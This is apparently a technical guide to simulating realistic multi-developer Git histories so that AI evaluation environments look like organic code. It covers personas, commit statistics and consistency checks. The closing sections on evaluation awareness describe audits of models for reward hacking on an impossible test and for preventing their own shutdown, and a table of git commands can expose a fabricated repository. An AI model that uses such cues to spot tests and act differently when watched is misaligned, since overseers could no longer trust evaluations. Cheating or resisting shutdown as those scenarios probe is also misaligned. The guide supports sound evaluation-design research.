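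Tihanyi and colleagues also compared how data flows through the programs, meaning how the variables depend on one another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical similarity was 0.40 between two programs by the same model and 0.19 between programs by different models. The comparison did not include personas, but personas that share a model probably share much of this structure, however different their comments look.

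Comments are a strong clue to which model wrote a program. When Bisztray and colleagues removed them from C programs written by five models, one classifier's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.5%. In a separate test, their best classifier could tell two closely related models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, apart 97.6% of the time. Several versions from one model family could therefore simulate different developers.

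These are all standalone programs, and models may become harder to tell apart when they extend the same code. The number of capable models is also limited, and a weaker one added for variety may fail the acceptance check more often.

Coding tools such as Codex and Cursor combine a model with their own instructions and templates. Ghaleb's classifier distinguished five of these tools in 33,580 pull requests, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97.2%. Codex raised this score because it was easy to recognise and produced nearly two thirds of the pull requests. An unweighted average over the five tools would be about 89%. The classifier relied mainly on commit messages, especially whether they ran over several lines.

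Such differences can be superficial. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, trained classifiers to tell agents' commits from human ones after removing the agents' signatures. The score for detecting Copilot's commits fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of them carried a standard merge template. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

Tools can also share the habit of writing long commit messages, which human developers lack. In the same study, the median commit message in a typical repository was 73 words long for Claude Code and 10 for humans, so most personas should include a limit on message length.

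### Settings and partial views

Sampling settings such as temperature control how randomly a model chooses each word. More randomness makes a developer's work vary more from one task to the next, but it doesn't create a consistent habit. The setting also may not be available. Salomon and colleagues planned to use a fixed temperature, but both of their models rejected the value, so they used the defaults. Reasoning effort looks more promising, since erosion varied with it on Snorkel AI's leaderboard.

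Giving each developer a different partial view of the repository changes the information they work from rather than their coding style. If Lin's agent can see only the invoice code, it may write a new date function because it can't see Owen's existing one. Agents also duplicate code they have read, so a partial view may affect where duplicates appear more than whether they appear.

Telling an agent not to look at certain files is a weak limit, because an agent with a command line can search everything in its working copy. The builder has to leave those files out of that copy. If the code can't run without them, the simulation can test the change against the full repository and return only the error messages to the agent.

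### How much each developer does, and where

The event schedule can set each developer's working hours, amount of work and areas of ownership, so these don't depend on a model. The best evidence for setting them separately for each developer comes from SocialSim, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA that challenged teams to predict a month of activity on GitHub. In *Massive Multi-Agent Data-Driven Simulations of the GitHub Ecosystem*, Blythe, Bollenbacher and colleagues (2019) simulated about 3 million users taking 30 million actions on 6 million repositories. Their agents were statistical models that produced events, such as opening a pull request, but didn't write code.

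Blythe and colleagues tried six kinds of agent. None was best on every measure, but the most successful overall simulated each user with an activity rate and a mix of actions and repositories based on that user's own past. They attribute its success to giving each agent distinct characteristics and to GitHub users changing their behaviour slowly.

This seems to conflict with Verena Herbold's finding that constant rates make a simulation too static. The findings probably differ because the SocialSim forecast covered one month, while she was simulating how whole projects evolve. Behaviour also changed over longer periods in Blythe and colleagues' data. A list of the 200 most active users shared over 75% of its names with a list based on the month before, but only 56% with one based on the previous seven months. Individual rates that change over time, like Marta's busy and quiet states, fit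 both findings.

In one of the SocialSim models, a simulated user chooses among their own repositories in proportion to their past activity in each. A similar rule can assign work within a single project. If Marta has made 12 of the 20 commits to the payments code, Owen six and Lin two, she has a 60% chance of getting the next payments task. Small early differences in who works on the code can then grow until one developer effectively owns it.

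### Job roles and personal habits

Frameworks like MetaGPT and ChatDev divide work between agents with different roles, such as architect, programmer and tester. A role determines which tasks an agent gets, but not necessarily how its code looks. A single model may write code the same way in every role, without the large differences in style that can exist even between human programmers with the same job.

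*An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems* (Donato, Hagar-Dent and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single model, using GPT-5 for both. The researchers wrote requirements for 12 existing Java projects and generated each project five times with each of three workflows. They compared the results with the human code using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that scores similarity from 0 to 1.

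| Workflow | Average similarity to the human code | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.21 | 0.04–0.06 |
| Agents with roles, working in sequence | 0.33 | 0.06–0.10 |
| Agents with roles, plus up to ten rounds of assessment and repair | 0.43 | 0.01 |

The scores varied most when agents simply worked in sequence, and hardly varied after repeated assessment. Donato and colleagues conclude that the repair loop makes the implementations converge. The evidence is indirect, because two programs can be equally similar to the human code and still differ from each other. If the conclusion is right, a simulation that sends every change through many rounds of review may lose some of the variety its personas create.

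The scores don't measure differences between the agents within a run. The agents had little reason to develop personal styles, since they were all prompted to act as senior engineers writing production-quality code.

A higher similarity score also doesn't mean the code looked organic. The single model scored 0.08 on the smallest projects and 0.43 on the largest, although it wrote only about 2% as much code as the largest projects contained. This may be partly because larger projects offer more classes to match. Donato and colleagues also found that much of the missing code, such as workarounds and partial refactorings, had accumulated over time in the original projects. Dividing the work among roles did not reproduce it.

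### Shared conventions

Real teams combine personal habits with shared conventions. If simulated developers had only personal habits, the repository would look like several unrelated projects joined together.

In *Learning to Commit*, Li and colleagues teach an agent a project's conventions. The agent attempts a past change without seeing the real one, then compares the two. It records in a document what it learned about naming, error handling, existing helper functions and the boundaries between modules, and reads that document before starting new work.

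The lessons made the agent better at choosing which files to edit. In the best of four set-ups, the overlap between its edited files and the maintainers' rose from 61% to 80%. The lessons did not seem to improve its style. In the one set-up with detailed results, two judge models rated the style of the agent with the lessons better than that of the agent without them in 27% of comparisons and worse in 38%. With only seven tasks, this is weak evidence in either direction.

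If the pattern holds, it suits a simulation, because developers could share knowledge of the project and still keep their own styles. The builder could generate such a document from the simulated history and give newcomers an outdated copy. The builder could also try to teach an agent one person's habits from that person's commits alone, but Li and colleagues did not test this, and their results on style are not encouraging.

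For the billing system, the shared conventions might be names like `tax_rate`, one folder for tests and one helper function for currency. The personas could then look like this:

| | Marta | Owen | Lin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A | B | A |
| Errors | Raises exceptions | Returns `None` | Copies the nearest existing code |
| Comments | Explains odd cases | Almost none | A docstring on every function |
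| Commit messages | One sentence | Three to five words | A summary and a reason |
| Tests | With every bug fix | When a reviewer asks | With every feature |
| Usual hours | Early morning | Office hours | Evenings |

Developers should also break the shared conventions occasionally. Telling an agent to follow a rule "usually" is unreliable, because the agent starts each session with no memory of how often it has followed the rule. If Owen should use the currency helper 80% of the time, the simulation can give each task a 20% chance of leaving the helper out of his instructions.

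### An authorship check

A builder can test whether the personas work by training an authorship classifier on the simulated developers and comparing its accuracy with that on human teams:

1. Choose several human projects of similar size, in the same language, with three main contributors. Use commits from before the preview of GitHub Copilot in June 2021, so that AI tools have had little influence.
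2. Take the same number of commits from each developer, human or simulated.
3. Remove names, email addresses and signatures.
4. Train the classifier on earlier commits and test it on later ones, in parts of the code that the training commits did not touch.
5. Repeat the test with commit messages only, with code only, and with code whose comments are gone and whose names have been replaced.
6. Compare the simulated team's accuracy with the range for the human teams.

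Step 4 prevents the classifier from identifying Marta just because she usually works on payments. Step 5 shows whether the personas affect the code. According to Ghaleb, code style is the main clue in studies of human authors, while commit messages reveal more about coding agents. A simulated team whose members the classifier can recognise only by their commit messages would therefore differ from a human one.

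With three developers, random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Suppose the classifier scores 60% on a human team and 66% on the simulated one, with 300 test commits each. The standard error of the difference is about 4 percentage points, so the 6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

A developer who commits rarely, such as Lin, may not provide enough training data. *AgenTag* (2026) describes a classifier that can add a new author from a few labelled examples without retraining. Its evaluation used pull requests by coding agents, so a builder would first have to check that it works for individual human developers.

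The goal is an accuracy within the human range. If the simulated developers are much easier to tell apart than human ones, the personas are probably caricatures and need fewer or looser rules. If their code is too hard to tell apart, the most promising remedy is to use different models. The builder should also compare early and late commits, because falling accuracy may mean that refactoring or imitation is making the styles converge. The check can't show that the habits look human, since three models with obviously artificial styles could also produce the right accuracy.

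## Many developers in one repository, and the commit record they leave

Marta, Owen and Lin all work on the same billing code, sometimes in the same week, and their agents start each session with no memory of earlier conversations. They can learn about each other's work only from the repository. The developers coordinate through its commit history while the project grows, and the agent under test can read that history afterwards.

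### Sharing code without sharing a conversation

If two agents edit the same folder at once, one can overwrite the other's unfinished work or run its tests on code that the other has just broken. Git's worktree feature avoids this by giving each agent its own folder and branch, connected to one shared history. When an agent finishes, the simulation merges its branch into the main one.

A merge can break a program even when Git reports no conflict. Suppose Owen renames the tax function while Lin, who started from yesterday's version, adds discount code that calls it by its old name. They edit different files, so Git combines their changes, and the discount code fails. The simulation therefore has to run the tests on the merged code as well as on each branch.

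Another agent can then review the change. In EvoX Genesis, the system Huang and colleagues used to build a C compiler, the reviewer is the parent agent that assigned the work. It reads the patch and a written report, checks the compiler output and test results, and confirms that the change stayed within the assigned scope.

Agents can also leave notes in the repository. Genesis keeps CONTEXT.md files in many of its directories and adds the relevant ones to each new agent's prompt. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) describes a company team whose coding agent kept a `.memory/` folder of decisions, lessons and disproved explanations, so that a new session would not investigate those explanations again.

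A builder may want to let some of these notes go out of date to leave room for misunderstandings. This can also happen unintentionally. When Genesis rewrote part of an astrophysics program in Rust, its agents created 26 context files and never updated seven of them, although the run lasted only 33 hours.

### EvoGit: agents without a coordinator

*EvoGit* (Huang, Cheng and Tan, 2025) describes a system in which no agent is in charge and agents never exchange messages. Each of the sixteen agents has its own branch and up to 120 turns, and tries one of two operations on each turn.

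In a mutation, the agent receives the task description, a list of the project's files, and a randomly chosen section of at most 128 lines from one file, and proposes a small edit. A language model then compares the versions before and after the edit, using the changed lines and the output of the build tools, and accepts the edit only if it is an improvement.

In a crossover, the agent combines versions from two branches. It finds their most recent common ancestor, works out what each branch has changed since then, and applies both sets of changes to the ancestor:

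```
Δ₁ = diff(ancestor, version 1)
Δ₂ = diff(ancestor, version 2)
new version = ancestor + Δ₁ + Δ₂
```

If both branches changed the same lines, the system resolves the conflict at random. It discards the result if it is worse than either parent.

Every 10 or 20 turns, a person picks one of the newest versions as the basis for further work, and may comment on what the program does but not on its code. The team used EvoGit to build a promotional website and a program that has a language model write solvers for a packing problem. They report that both worked, but they used no numerical measures, so the quality of the code is hard to judge.

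A simulation could borrow EvoGit's small random view, which leaves an agent unaware of most of the project. Random conflict resolution might also be useful, because it can drop one developer's edit, as a careless human merge can. The acceptance rule is less suitable because it forbids changes that make the code worse or restructure many files, and the team notes that ordinary Git histories contain both.

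### EvoX Genesis: managers and executors

Genesis, which shares two researchers with EvoGit, has a hierarchy instead. Each agent works at a position with two coordinates:

```
w = (v, p)
```

A manager divides its task among subdirectories and starts an agent for each one, all working from the same accepted version of the whole project. Those agents can delegate further. At the lowest level, executors write and test the code. Each agent may edit only its own part of the repository. When a parent accepts a change, the project moves to a new version. Later agents can learn from a rejected change only if someone saved the findings in a note or a test.

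For the C compiler, the agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash and started from a repository with two configuration files and no compiler code. People wrote the specification, chose the outside tests and started each of the two phases. Up to 29 agents worked at once, and the median session lasted about 13 minutes. After 123.4 hours and about $44 in model charges, the repository had 248,989 lines, including comments, blank lines and documentation.

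The system started 1,065 agents and archived records for 1,019. Huang and colleagues could place 1,015 of these in the hierarchy, and 929 of them, or 91.53%, contributed a commit to the final version's history. Later agents may have rewritten the code in those commits, so the percentage doesn't measure how much of that code survived. Of the other 86 sessions, 78 changed nothing, five produced work that nobody integrated, and three had missing data. A believable human project would probably have more than five abandoned contributions in a thousand sessions.

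To check whether repairs lasted, the agents used Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled the same 100 programs at three points in the project and compared the results with those of Clang, an established compiler.

| | Correct | Did not compile | Wrong output | Timed out with both compilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repairs | 61 | 29 | 6 | 4 |
| After repairs | 93 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
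| After a later revision | 93 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The finished compiler also passed all 220 programs in one standard test collection and 32 of the 36 tested from another. The agents had therefore built on each other's work without breaking these functions, which is necessary for a simulation's repository to stay usable. But this was a single run, and the team has not yet compared the hierarchy with a simpler arrangement.

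Sixty-nine hours into the compiler's history, an agent accidentally committed a 74,107-line file that the compiler had generated, and the parent agent removed it three seconds later. People make this mistake too, but they can't notice and fix it that quickly. A builder who keeps such an accident should change the dates so that the correction comes hours or days later.

### Continuing with another model

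In a separate experiment, GLM 5.2 had built a different version of the compiler. The team gave copies of it to two groups of new agents, one running on GLM 5.2 and the other on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Both groups received the same instruction to finish the remaining work, and neither saw the earlier conversations.

| | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Agents started | 98 | 178 |
| Hours | 22.0 | 17.1 |
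| Commits on the main line | 88 | 31 |
| Lines added to the original 105,420 | 11,571 | 27,734 |
| Lines added per main-line commit | 131 | 895 |
| LLVM tests passed | 1,445 of 1,448 | 1,820 of 1,820 |

The test results can't be compared because each group removed different cases from the collection. The commits are more relevant to a simulation. From the same starting point, one model's main-line commits added almost seven times as much code on average as the other's. With only one run per model, this could be partly chance, but it suggests that changing models may also change the size of commits in a simulated history.

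A simulation can use the same coordination methods as EvoGit and Genesis, but it needs a different commit record, because neither system was meant to imitate human developers. In a screenshot of EvoGit's history, a commit message starts with "gpt-4o:", and Genesis's compiler grew from nothing to almost 250,000 lines in five days.

### Two dates on every commit

Git stores an author and a committer for each commit, with a date for each. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) describes the author date as the time when somebody originally made the commit, and the commit date as the time when somebody applied it to their repository. They often match. If Owen writes the new tax rate on Friday and Marta applies his commit to the main branch on Monday, they don't:

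```
Author:      Owen
AuthorDate:  Fri 24 Jan 2025 09:40
Commit:      Marta
CommitDate:  Mon 27 Jan 2025 07:15
```

The author and committer dates also differ after a developer rebases, which means moving a series of commits onto a newer version of the code. According to *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022), Git keeps the author dates during a rebase but resets the committer dates to the current time. Commits written over several days can therefore have committer dates only seconds apart.

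A simulation that runs in an afternoon has to set both dates itself, which Git allows. The formula for waiting times doesn't account for nights and weekends. If the billing schedule starts at midnight on Monday 6 January 2025, Owen's tax change falls on a Thursday at about 21:40, although he works office hours, and Marta's PDF export falls on a Sunday at about 03:30. The simulation should therefore move each commit to that developer's next working period.

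Real commit dates contain some errors because they depend on the clock of the developer's computer, as *Constructing Temporal Networks of OSS Programming Language Ecosystems* (2023) points out. *The Empirical Commit Frequency Distribution of Open Source Projects* (2014) found impossible dates in fewer than one in a thousand commits. These dates were earlier than most version-control systems or later than the database itself, sometimes as late as the 22nd century. *Do Programmers Work at Night or During the Weekend?* (2018) mentions old Apache commits without time zones, possibly because they came from another version-control system.

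Sorting commits by date doesn't always give the order in which the code developed. *Library Adoption Dynamics in Software Teams* (2020) gives the example of a developer who commits on Monday and Wednesday, then returns the project to Monday's version on Friday. Reconstructing the order requires following the link from each commit to its parent.

### How large commits are

Most commits are small, but a few are enormous. Kolassa, Riehle and Salim (2014), in *A Model of the Commit Size Distribution of Open Source*, measured 8.7 million commits from 2008 and earlier. The median was 16 lines and the mean about 466. One commit in ten had more than 261 lines. They found that a generalised Pareto distribution fitted the sizes well. Solving its formula for the size gives a way to draw random values:

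```
size = θ + (σ / ξ) × ((1 − u)^(−ξ) − 1)
```

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1. For projects with up to five developers, like the billing system, the fitted values are θ = 0.5, σ = 14.249 and ξ = 1.5969. A u of 0.25 gives about 6 lines, 0.5 gives 19, and 0.9 gives 344.

The formula needs an upper limit. At u = 0.99 it gives almost 14,000 lines, and its theoretical mean is infinite because ξ is greater than 1. Kolassa and colleagues tested the fit only up to the 95th percentile, so the formula is unreliable for the largest commits. The exact shape of the distribution is also disputed. *Dynamics of Open-Source Software Developer's Commit Behavior* (2013) cites earlier reports of a power law, but *Power laws in code repositories* (2019) found that true power laws were unlikely in the repositories it examined. Business software may have more large commits, since *Developer Belief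 vs. Reality* (2014) found that commit frequency fell more slowly with size in the closed-source projects it analysed.

An agent can't reliably write exactly 19 lines, so the distribution is more useful for planning the scope of events and checking the finished history. If an agent produces one large change, the simulation can make it split the work into several commits. *AtomicCommitBench* (2026), a benchmark for this task, requires each intermediate version to be valid, because developers may later want to inspect or undo a single commit.

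### What agents' commits look like

Horikawa and colleagues report recent medians from 1,226 repositories. Each commit counts equally in these medians, so they differ from the medians for a typical repository.

| Author and period | Lines changed | Words in message |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, 2020–21 | 16 | 7 |
| Humans, 2023–24 | 16 | 8 |
| Humans, 2025–26 | 21 | 9 |
| Copilot, 2025–26 | 26 | 14 |
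| Cursor, 2025–26 | 41 | 36 |
| Claude Code, 2025–26 | 60 | 65 |

Human habits changed slightly over these years, and messages starting with a standard label such as "fix:" became more common in most of the repositories. Some of the recent "human" commits may come from agents that left no signature. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues note that OpenAI Codex commits appear under the developer's own login and that fewer than 2% carry any marker. A simulated history covering several years should show similar gradual changes.

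Other studies also found that agents make larger commits. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that AI-assisted commits typically add and delete more lines than human ones, though the median number of files is two for both.

Message length and commit size are the most important properties to correct. In Horikawa and colleagues' tests, a detector's score for distinguishing agents from humans fell from 0.79 to 0.65 when the detector could not use features of the message (0.5 is guessing). When they compared Claude Code's commits with human ones of similar size and message length, the score was 0.54. These detectors judged one commit at a time, but an agent that reads the whole log may notice that hundreds of short messages have the same tone.

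### Reverts and repairs that fail

A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* reports that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, a rate 32% lower than for human commits, which implies that they reverted about 1.6% of those. At that rate, the billing system, with three commits a week, would have two or three reverts a year.

Many failed changes lead to another repair instead of a revert. Pinto followed a coding agent through eight database incidents at a company. In five of them, the agent's first explanation was wrong. One problem took three commits because the first fix did not stop the failures. In another, the agent ruled out six explanations before a change to a deployment setting solved the problem without a fix commit.

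A history in which every bug has exactly one successful fix would therefore look too tidy. The bug procedure described earlier can avoid this by letting a faulty repair through and scheduling another report. The simulation could also keep a few unmerged branches, such as Lin's first attempt at foreign currencies, as long as the main branch contains a reason for abandoning them or somebody later solves the problem differently.

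### Histories that developers rewrite or import

Even in a real project, the Git history is not always accurate, because developers can edit, combine or remove past commits. Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents and its parents' identifiers, so changing one commit also changes the identifier of every later commit built on it.

*Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) compared archived copies of 111 million public repositories from different times and found such changes in 1.22 million, or 1.1%. The true share is probably higher, because the archive misses changes made between its visits. The changes were more common in popular projects, appearing in 3.3% of those with at least 1,000 stars, compared with 0.3% of those with at most one.

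Pull request branches accounted for 38% of the alterations, which fits the common practice of tidying work before merging it. Main branches accounted for 11%. Of the 8.7 million commits that developers altered directly, 13.3% changed only in details such as the date, author or message. Developers also rewrote history to remove passwords and private keys they had committed by mistake.

The builder of a simulation can rewrite the repository's history, and somebody who downloads only the final version can't see that it has changed. The agents can therefore work with real dates and long messages, and the builder can correct both before the test. A planted fake password can also stay in an old commit after a simulated developer has deleted it from the current files, as happens when real developers don't rewrite the history.

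A real history can also start abruptly. The codebase that Pinto studied began in July 2026 with a single commit of about 241,000 lines. Somebody had built that version with an AI agent on Replit, an online development platform, before the company imported it. Over the next four months, five developers added 1,019 commits. Of these, 29% listed an AI tool as co-author, although only two of the five developers used that label.

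A builder could copy this pattern by generating a first version in one shot, importing it as a single commit and simulating only the later changes. That would take less work, but the imported code would not have been built up through gradual changes. The case also shows that neither a huge first commit nor obvious AI involvement proves that a repository is artificial.

### Keeping the record consistent

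A fabricated record can be plausible in each detail and still contradict itself. The most obvious contradiction is a dependency released after the commit that uses it. Suppose Marta's PDF export is dated January 2025, but her agent installed a library version released in 2026. To prevent this, the simulation should offer each agent only the packages that existed on the simulated date. *BugSwarm* (2019) describes a similar need when rebuilding old software, whose dependencies may have to be "time-traveled" to earlier versions. Copyright years, dates in file names and new language features can also contradict the simulated date.

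Commit messages have to match the changes they describe. An agent that writes its message before finishing may mention tests it later removes. Writing the message from the final diff, in the developer's usual style, is safer. A vague message like "fix invoices" is believable, but a specific message that is wrong needs some explanation.

Each commit's author has to be a simulated developer who supposedly knows the code it changes. If Lin leaves in June, new work under her name should stop then, although somebody might merge her old branch in July. The commit history should attribute the lines in Owen's half-finished migration to him. A builder who adds a flaw by hand after the simulation should therefore insert it into the commit where it belongs and replay the later commits.

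Past versions should also have been able to build at the time, apart from occasional mistakes that somebody soon repaired, but they don't all have to build today. *Compilation of Commit Changes within Java Source Code Repositories* (2024) could compile fewer than 15% of the old versions it tested with the projects' own build scripts, although other studies had found higher rates. It is believable that an old version fails to build because it needs a package that is no longer available, but not that a long run of versions calls a function nobody had written yet.

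An agent with a command line can check much of this using ordinary Git commands:

| Command | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|
| `git log --format=fuller` | Months of work created within hours; commits outside a developer's usual hours or after the developer left |
| `git log --stat` | Changes of nearly equal size; messages that don't match the edited files |
| `git log -p -- requirements.txt` | Dependencies newer than the commit that added them |
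| `git shortlog -sne --all` | The builder's own name or email address among the authors |
| `git blame` | Supposedly old irregularities that all come from one recent commit |
| `git bisect run` | The commit where a build or test first failed |
| `git branch -a` | Branches named after agents or personas |
| `git fsck --unreachable` | Rejected attempts that are no longer part of any branch |

Git doesn't record when a library version came out, so the agent needs its own knowledge or internet access to recognise a dependency released after the date of the commit that uses it. It can find the other faults offline.

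Rejected attempts are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the normal log. Git eventually deletes them, but a repository fresh from a simulation may still contain hundreds. A new clone normally leaves them out, but a clone from a folder on the same computer can include them unless the builder adds the option `--no-local`.

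## Testing whether the result resembles organic code

A repository can have a consistent commit record and still look artificial, for example if all its files are about the same length. To test for this, a builder can measure traits such as duplication and compare them with those of human repositories, or ask a judge, usually a language model, to pick the synthetic repository out of a pair. Measurements show what to fix but miss any trait nobody thought to measure. A judge can pick up on those traits too, but its verdicts are noisy and hard to interpret.

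### Shortcuts that developers admit to

Developers sometimes admit to a shortcut in a comment, such as "TODO: fix this properly". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) used an automatic detector to find such comments in 477 Python projects. A third of the projects were tools and applications for language models, a third were other machine learning projects, and a third involved neither.

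| | Language-model software | Machine learning | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Files with at least one such comment | 45.7% | 53.4% | 50.8% |
| Median time before a project's first one | 492 days | 204 days | 1,005 days |
| Median time before removal | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
| Share that developers removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
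| Share removed, first one in each file | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Developers eventually removed about half of these comments, but less than 5% of those that were the first in their file. Selvanayagam and colleagues conclude that early compromises become too difficult to revisit. This is a form of accretion that a script can count. A simulated developer that clears up every old TODO whenever it opens a file would produce the opposite pattern.

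The levels are less reliable. When the researchers read 377 flagged comments from the language-model projects, they found that 44% admitted no debt. If the detector is equally wrong about other software, the true share there is closer to 1.8% than 3.2%. The file and comment figures are also hard to reconcile. In the other software, 10,359 files had an admission of debt, but the current code contains only 3,896 such admissions, so the file figures may include comments that developers have since removed. A builder should run the same detector on the simulated project and on human ones, so that its mistakes affect both, rather than aim for 3.23%.

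The human projects should also be about as old as the simulated one is meant to be. An earlier study of machine-learning projects found that developers first admitted technical debt in a typical file after 10 days. In 2025, Selvanayagam and colleagues measured projects from the same collection and got 441 days. They attribute the change to the projects maturing and losing many of their experimental files.

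### Duplicates, names and file sizes

Code clones are pieces of code that are identical or differ only in details such as names and values. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 15% to 35% of methods in eight well-known projects, including Kafka and Pandas, had a clone within the same project. At the file level, the share was 45% to 100%.

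These figures only cover code that a detector had flagged as probably machine-written, so they are not a clean baseline for human-written code. In five of the eight projects, tests were the largest category of flagged code, and tests are often repetitive.

The detector flagged 82% of the code in Go-github and 57% in Guava for 2021, when AI coding tools had only just appeared. Ji and colleagues caution against reading these early figures as evidence of actual AI use. If a detector flags that much human code, its results are weak evidence of whether the code in a simulated repository looks human.

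The human averages for verbosity (0.19) and erosion (0.34) from Orlanski and colleagues are better baselines for duplication and complexity. For naming and file size, the builder will probably have to measure some human repositories. A script can count how many names follow each convention and how many different names the code uses for the same thing, such as `customer_id`, `cust_id` and `client_no`.

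Comparing average file size is not enough. Ten files of 200 lines have the same average as nine files of 50 lines and one of 1,550, but the second project looks much more like one that people kept adding to.

### Why matching each measure separately is not enough

Suppose 30% of the names in a human project are written like `taxRate` and the rest like `tax_rate`. The 30% may all be in files that one developer wrote before leaving. If someone instead takes a finished program and renames a random 30% of its variables, both styles appear in every file. A reader would quickly notice the difference between the two projects, even though the overall percentage is the same.

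*Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this problem from the software company Eon, which generates the business records of fictional companies, such as customers, deals and support tickets. The test shuffles each column of a finished table independently. The shuffled copy has the same values in every column, but large customers no longer tend to have large deals. Eon then checks whether a classifier can tell the original rows from the shuffled ones. If it can't, the original table never contained the relationship between customer size and deal size.

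A builder could apply this to a table with one row per file and columns for its main author, age, naming style, error handling, complexity and number of debt comments. If the irregularities came from events in the project's past, a file's author and age should help predict its style. If shuffling makes no difference, the flaws are probably scattered at random or the developers have no distinct habits. A successful classifier only shows that some relationships exist, so the builder should also run the test on human repositories and compare the accuracy.

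Statistical checks can also miss obvious signs of automatic generation, so Eon uses both a scorecard of 28 checks and a detector that searches for such signs. For example, if employees have numbered names, the statistics about deals don't change, but the detector finds the names. The detector can miss customer activity that varies slightly but is still far too even. In a repository, searching the commit record for contradictions serves the same purpose as the detector.

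Across 23 fictional companies, improvements to the generator raised the average score from 60.3 to 99.1 out of 100 and reduced the share of flagged records from 55.2% to zero. This is good evidence that the tools helped Eon fix known problems, but it is weak evidence that the records look real, because the generator draws its values from the same reference statistics that the scorecard checks, and the evaluation used no real company's data. A builder who adjusts the simulated developers until they match the human baselines will have the same problem, and should leave a few measures out of the tuning for a final test.

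Results from small projects can also vary widely with the random seed. In a fictional company with 12 customers, the same correlation was 0.55 with one seed and −0.26 with another. A billing system with 40 files could give similarly unstable results, so the builder should simulate the project several times before drawing conclusions.

### Asking a judge

The most relevant judge test comes from research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that notices the test may behave better. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied this problem at Anthropic in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, using Petri, a tool for finding bad behaviour in models. In Petri, a model called the auditor tests another model, called the target. The auditor makes up a situation, writes the user's messages and invents the results of any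 commands.

Kissane and colleagues gave a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to rank them by realism. They repeated this for each audit with 25 to 30 real transcripts and calculated a realism win rate:

```
realism win rate = pairs in which the judge ranked
                   the audit as more realistic
                   ÷ all pairs
```

A judge that guessed would give a win rate of about 50%.

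The main experiment used 50 audits, ten for each of five scenarios, to test for reward hacking, which here means cheating on a coding task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, target and judge. The target had to fix a bug and make the tests pass without changing them, but one test was impossible to pass. When the auditor invented everything itself, the average win rate was 4.6%. When it could copy from a collection of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the win rate rose to 32.8%.

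For one scenario, the researchers also examined the judge's reasons for recognising the audits. With the real material, the judge was much less likely to call a transcript "too clean" and less likely to mention unrealistic users or artificial pressure. It mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a more complicated environment was harder for the auditor to track. A simulated repository should avoid this problem, because its files exist and the target can run real commands on them.

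The target's rate of cheating did not change significantly as the audits became more realistic. Kissane and colleagues consider this result preliminary, since a model might change its behaviour only once it is almost certain that it is or isn't being tested.

This study only indirectly supports the idea that realistic code makes a test harder to recognise. The codebases were real, not simulated, and the auditor always received them together with real prompts and tools. Real prompts and tools without codebases also raised the win rate substantially. The main experiment had no condition with codebases alone, so it is unclear how much the code contributed.

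The task can also reveal that a scenario is a test, however realistic the code is. In another scenario, the target learned that a newer model was about to replace it and had a chance to prevent its shutdown. The win rate was close to 0% even with the real material. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* that an unrealistic environment remains a problem when the task is ordinary. They started each audit with the first message of a real coding session and compared it with that session. Although the task was the same, the best single method for improving realism had a win rate below 20% for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The auditor still invented the tool results in these audits,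 so a repository with real files might do better.

### Problems with the win rate

The realism win rate is sensitive to presentation order. In 2026, Menon had two judge models compare ten audit transcripts with ten real conversations, showing each pair in both orders. The audits' win rate was higher when the audit came second, by 30 to 43 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and by 7 to 9 with Opus 4.5.

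The effect of order on Sonnet 4.5's judgments is larger than the whole rise from 4.6% to 32.8%, which was measured with the same judge. If the order in that experiment was random, the rise is still meaningful, because the bias would affect all the conditions similarly. The exact percentages are harder to interpret.

Menon also asked the judges to rate each transcript separately, from 0 to 10. Every real conversation had a higher average rating than every audit, which would give the audits a win rate of 0%. In the paired comparisons, the audits won between 28% and 45% of the time with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and between 4.4% and 7% with Opus 4.5, averaged over both orders.

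It is unclear whether comparing pairs or rating each item separately is better. Menon concludes that comparing pairs makes audits seem more realistic than the same judges' separate ratings imply. But separate ratings can also be wrong, as Kissane and colleagues found when Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests. Menon's study was small, and its scenarios involved shutdown and tampering with oversight, which a judge may recognise from the task alone.

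Win rates also depend heavily on the judge. Ahlqvist and colleagues had each target model judge its own audits, and standard Petri audits won 10% of comparisons when Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, 2% with Opus 4.8 and 1% with GPT-5.5. They acknowledge that nobody has checked these verdicts against human judgments.

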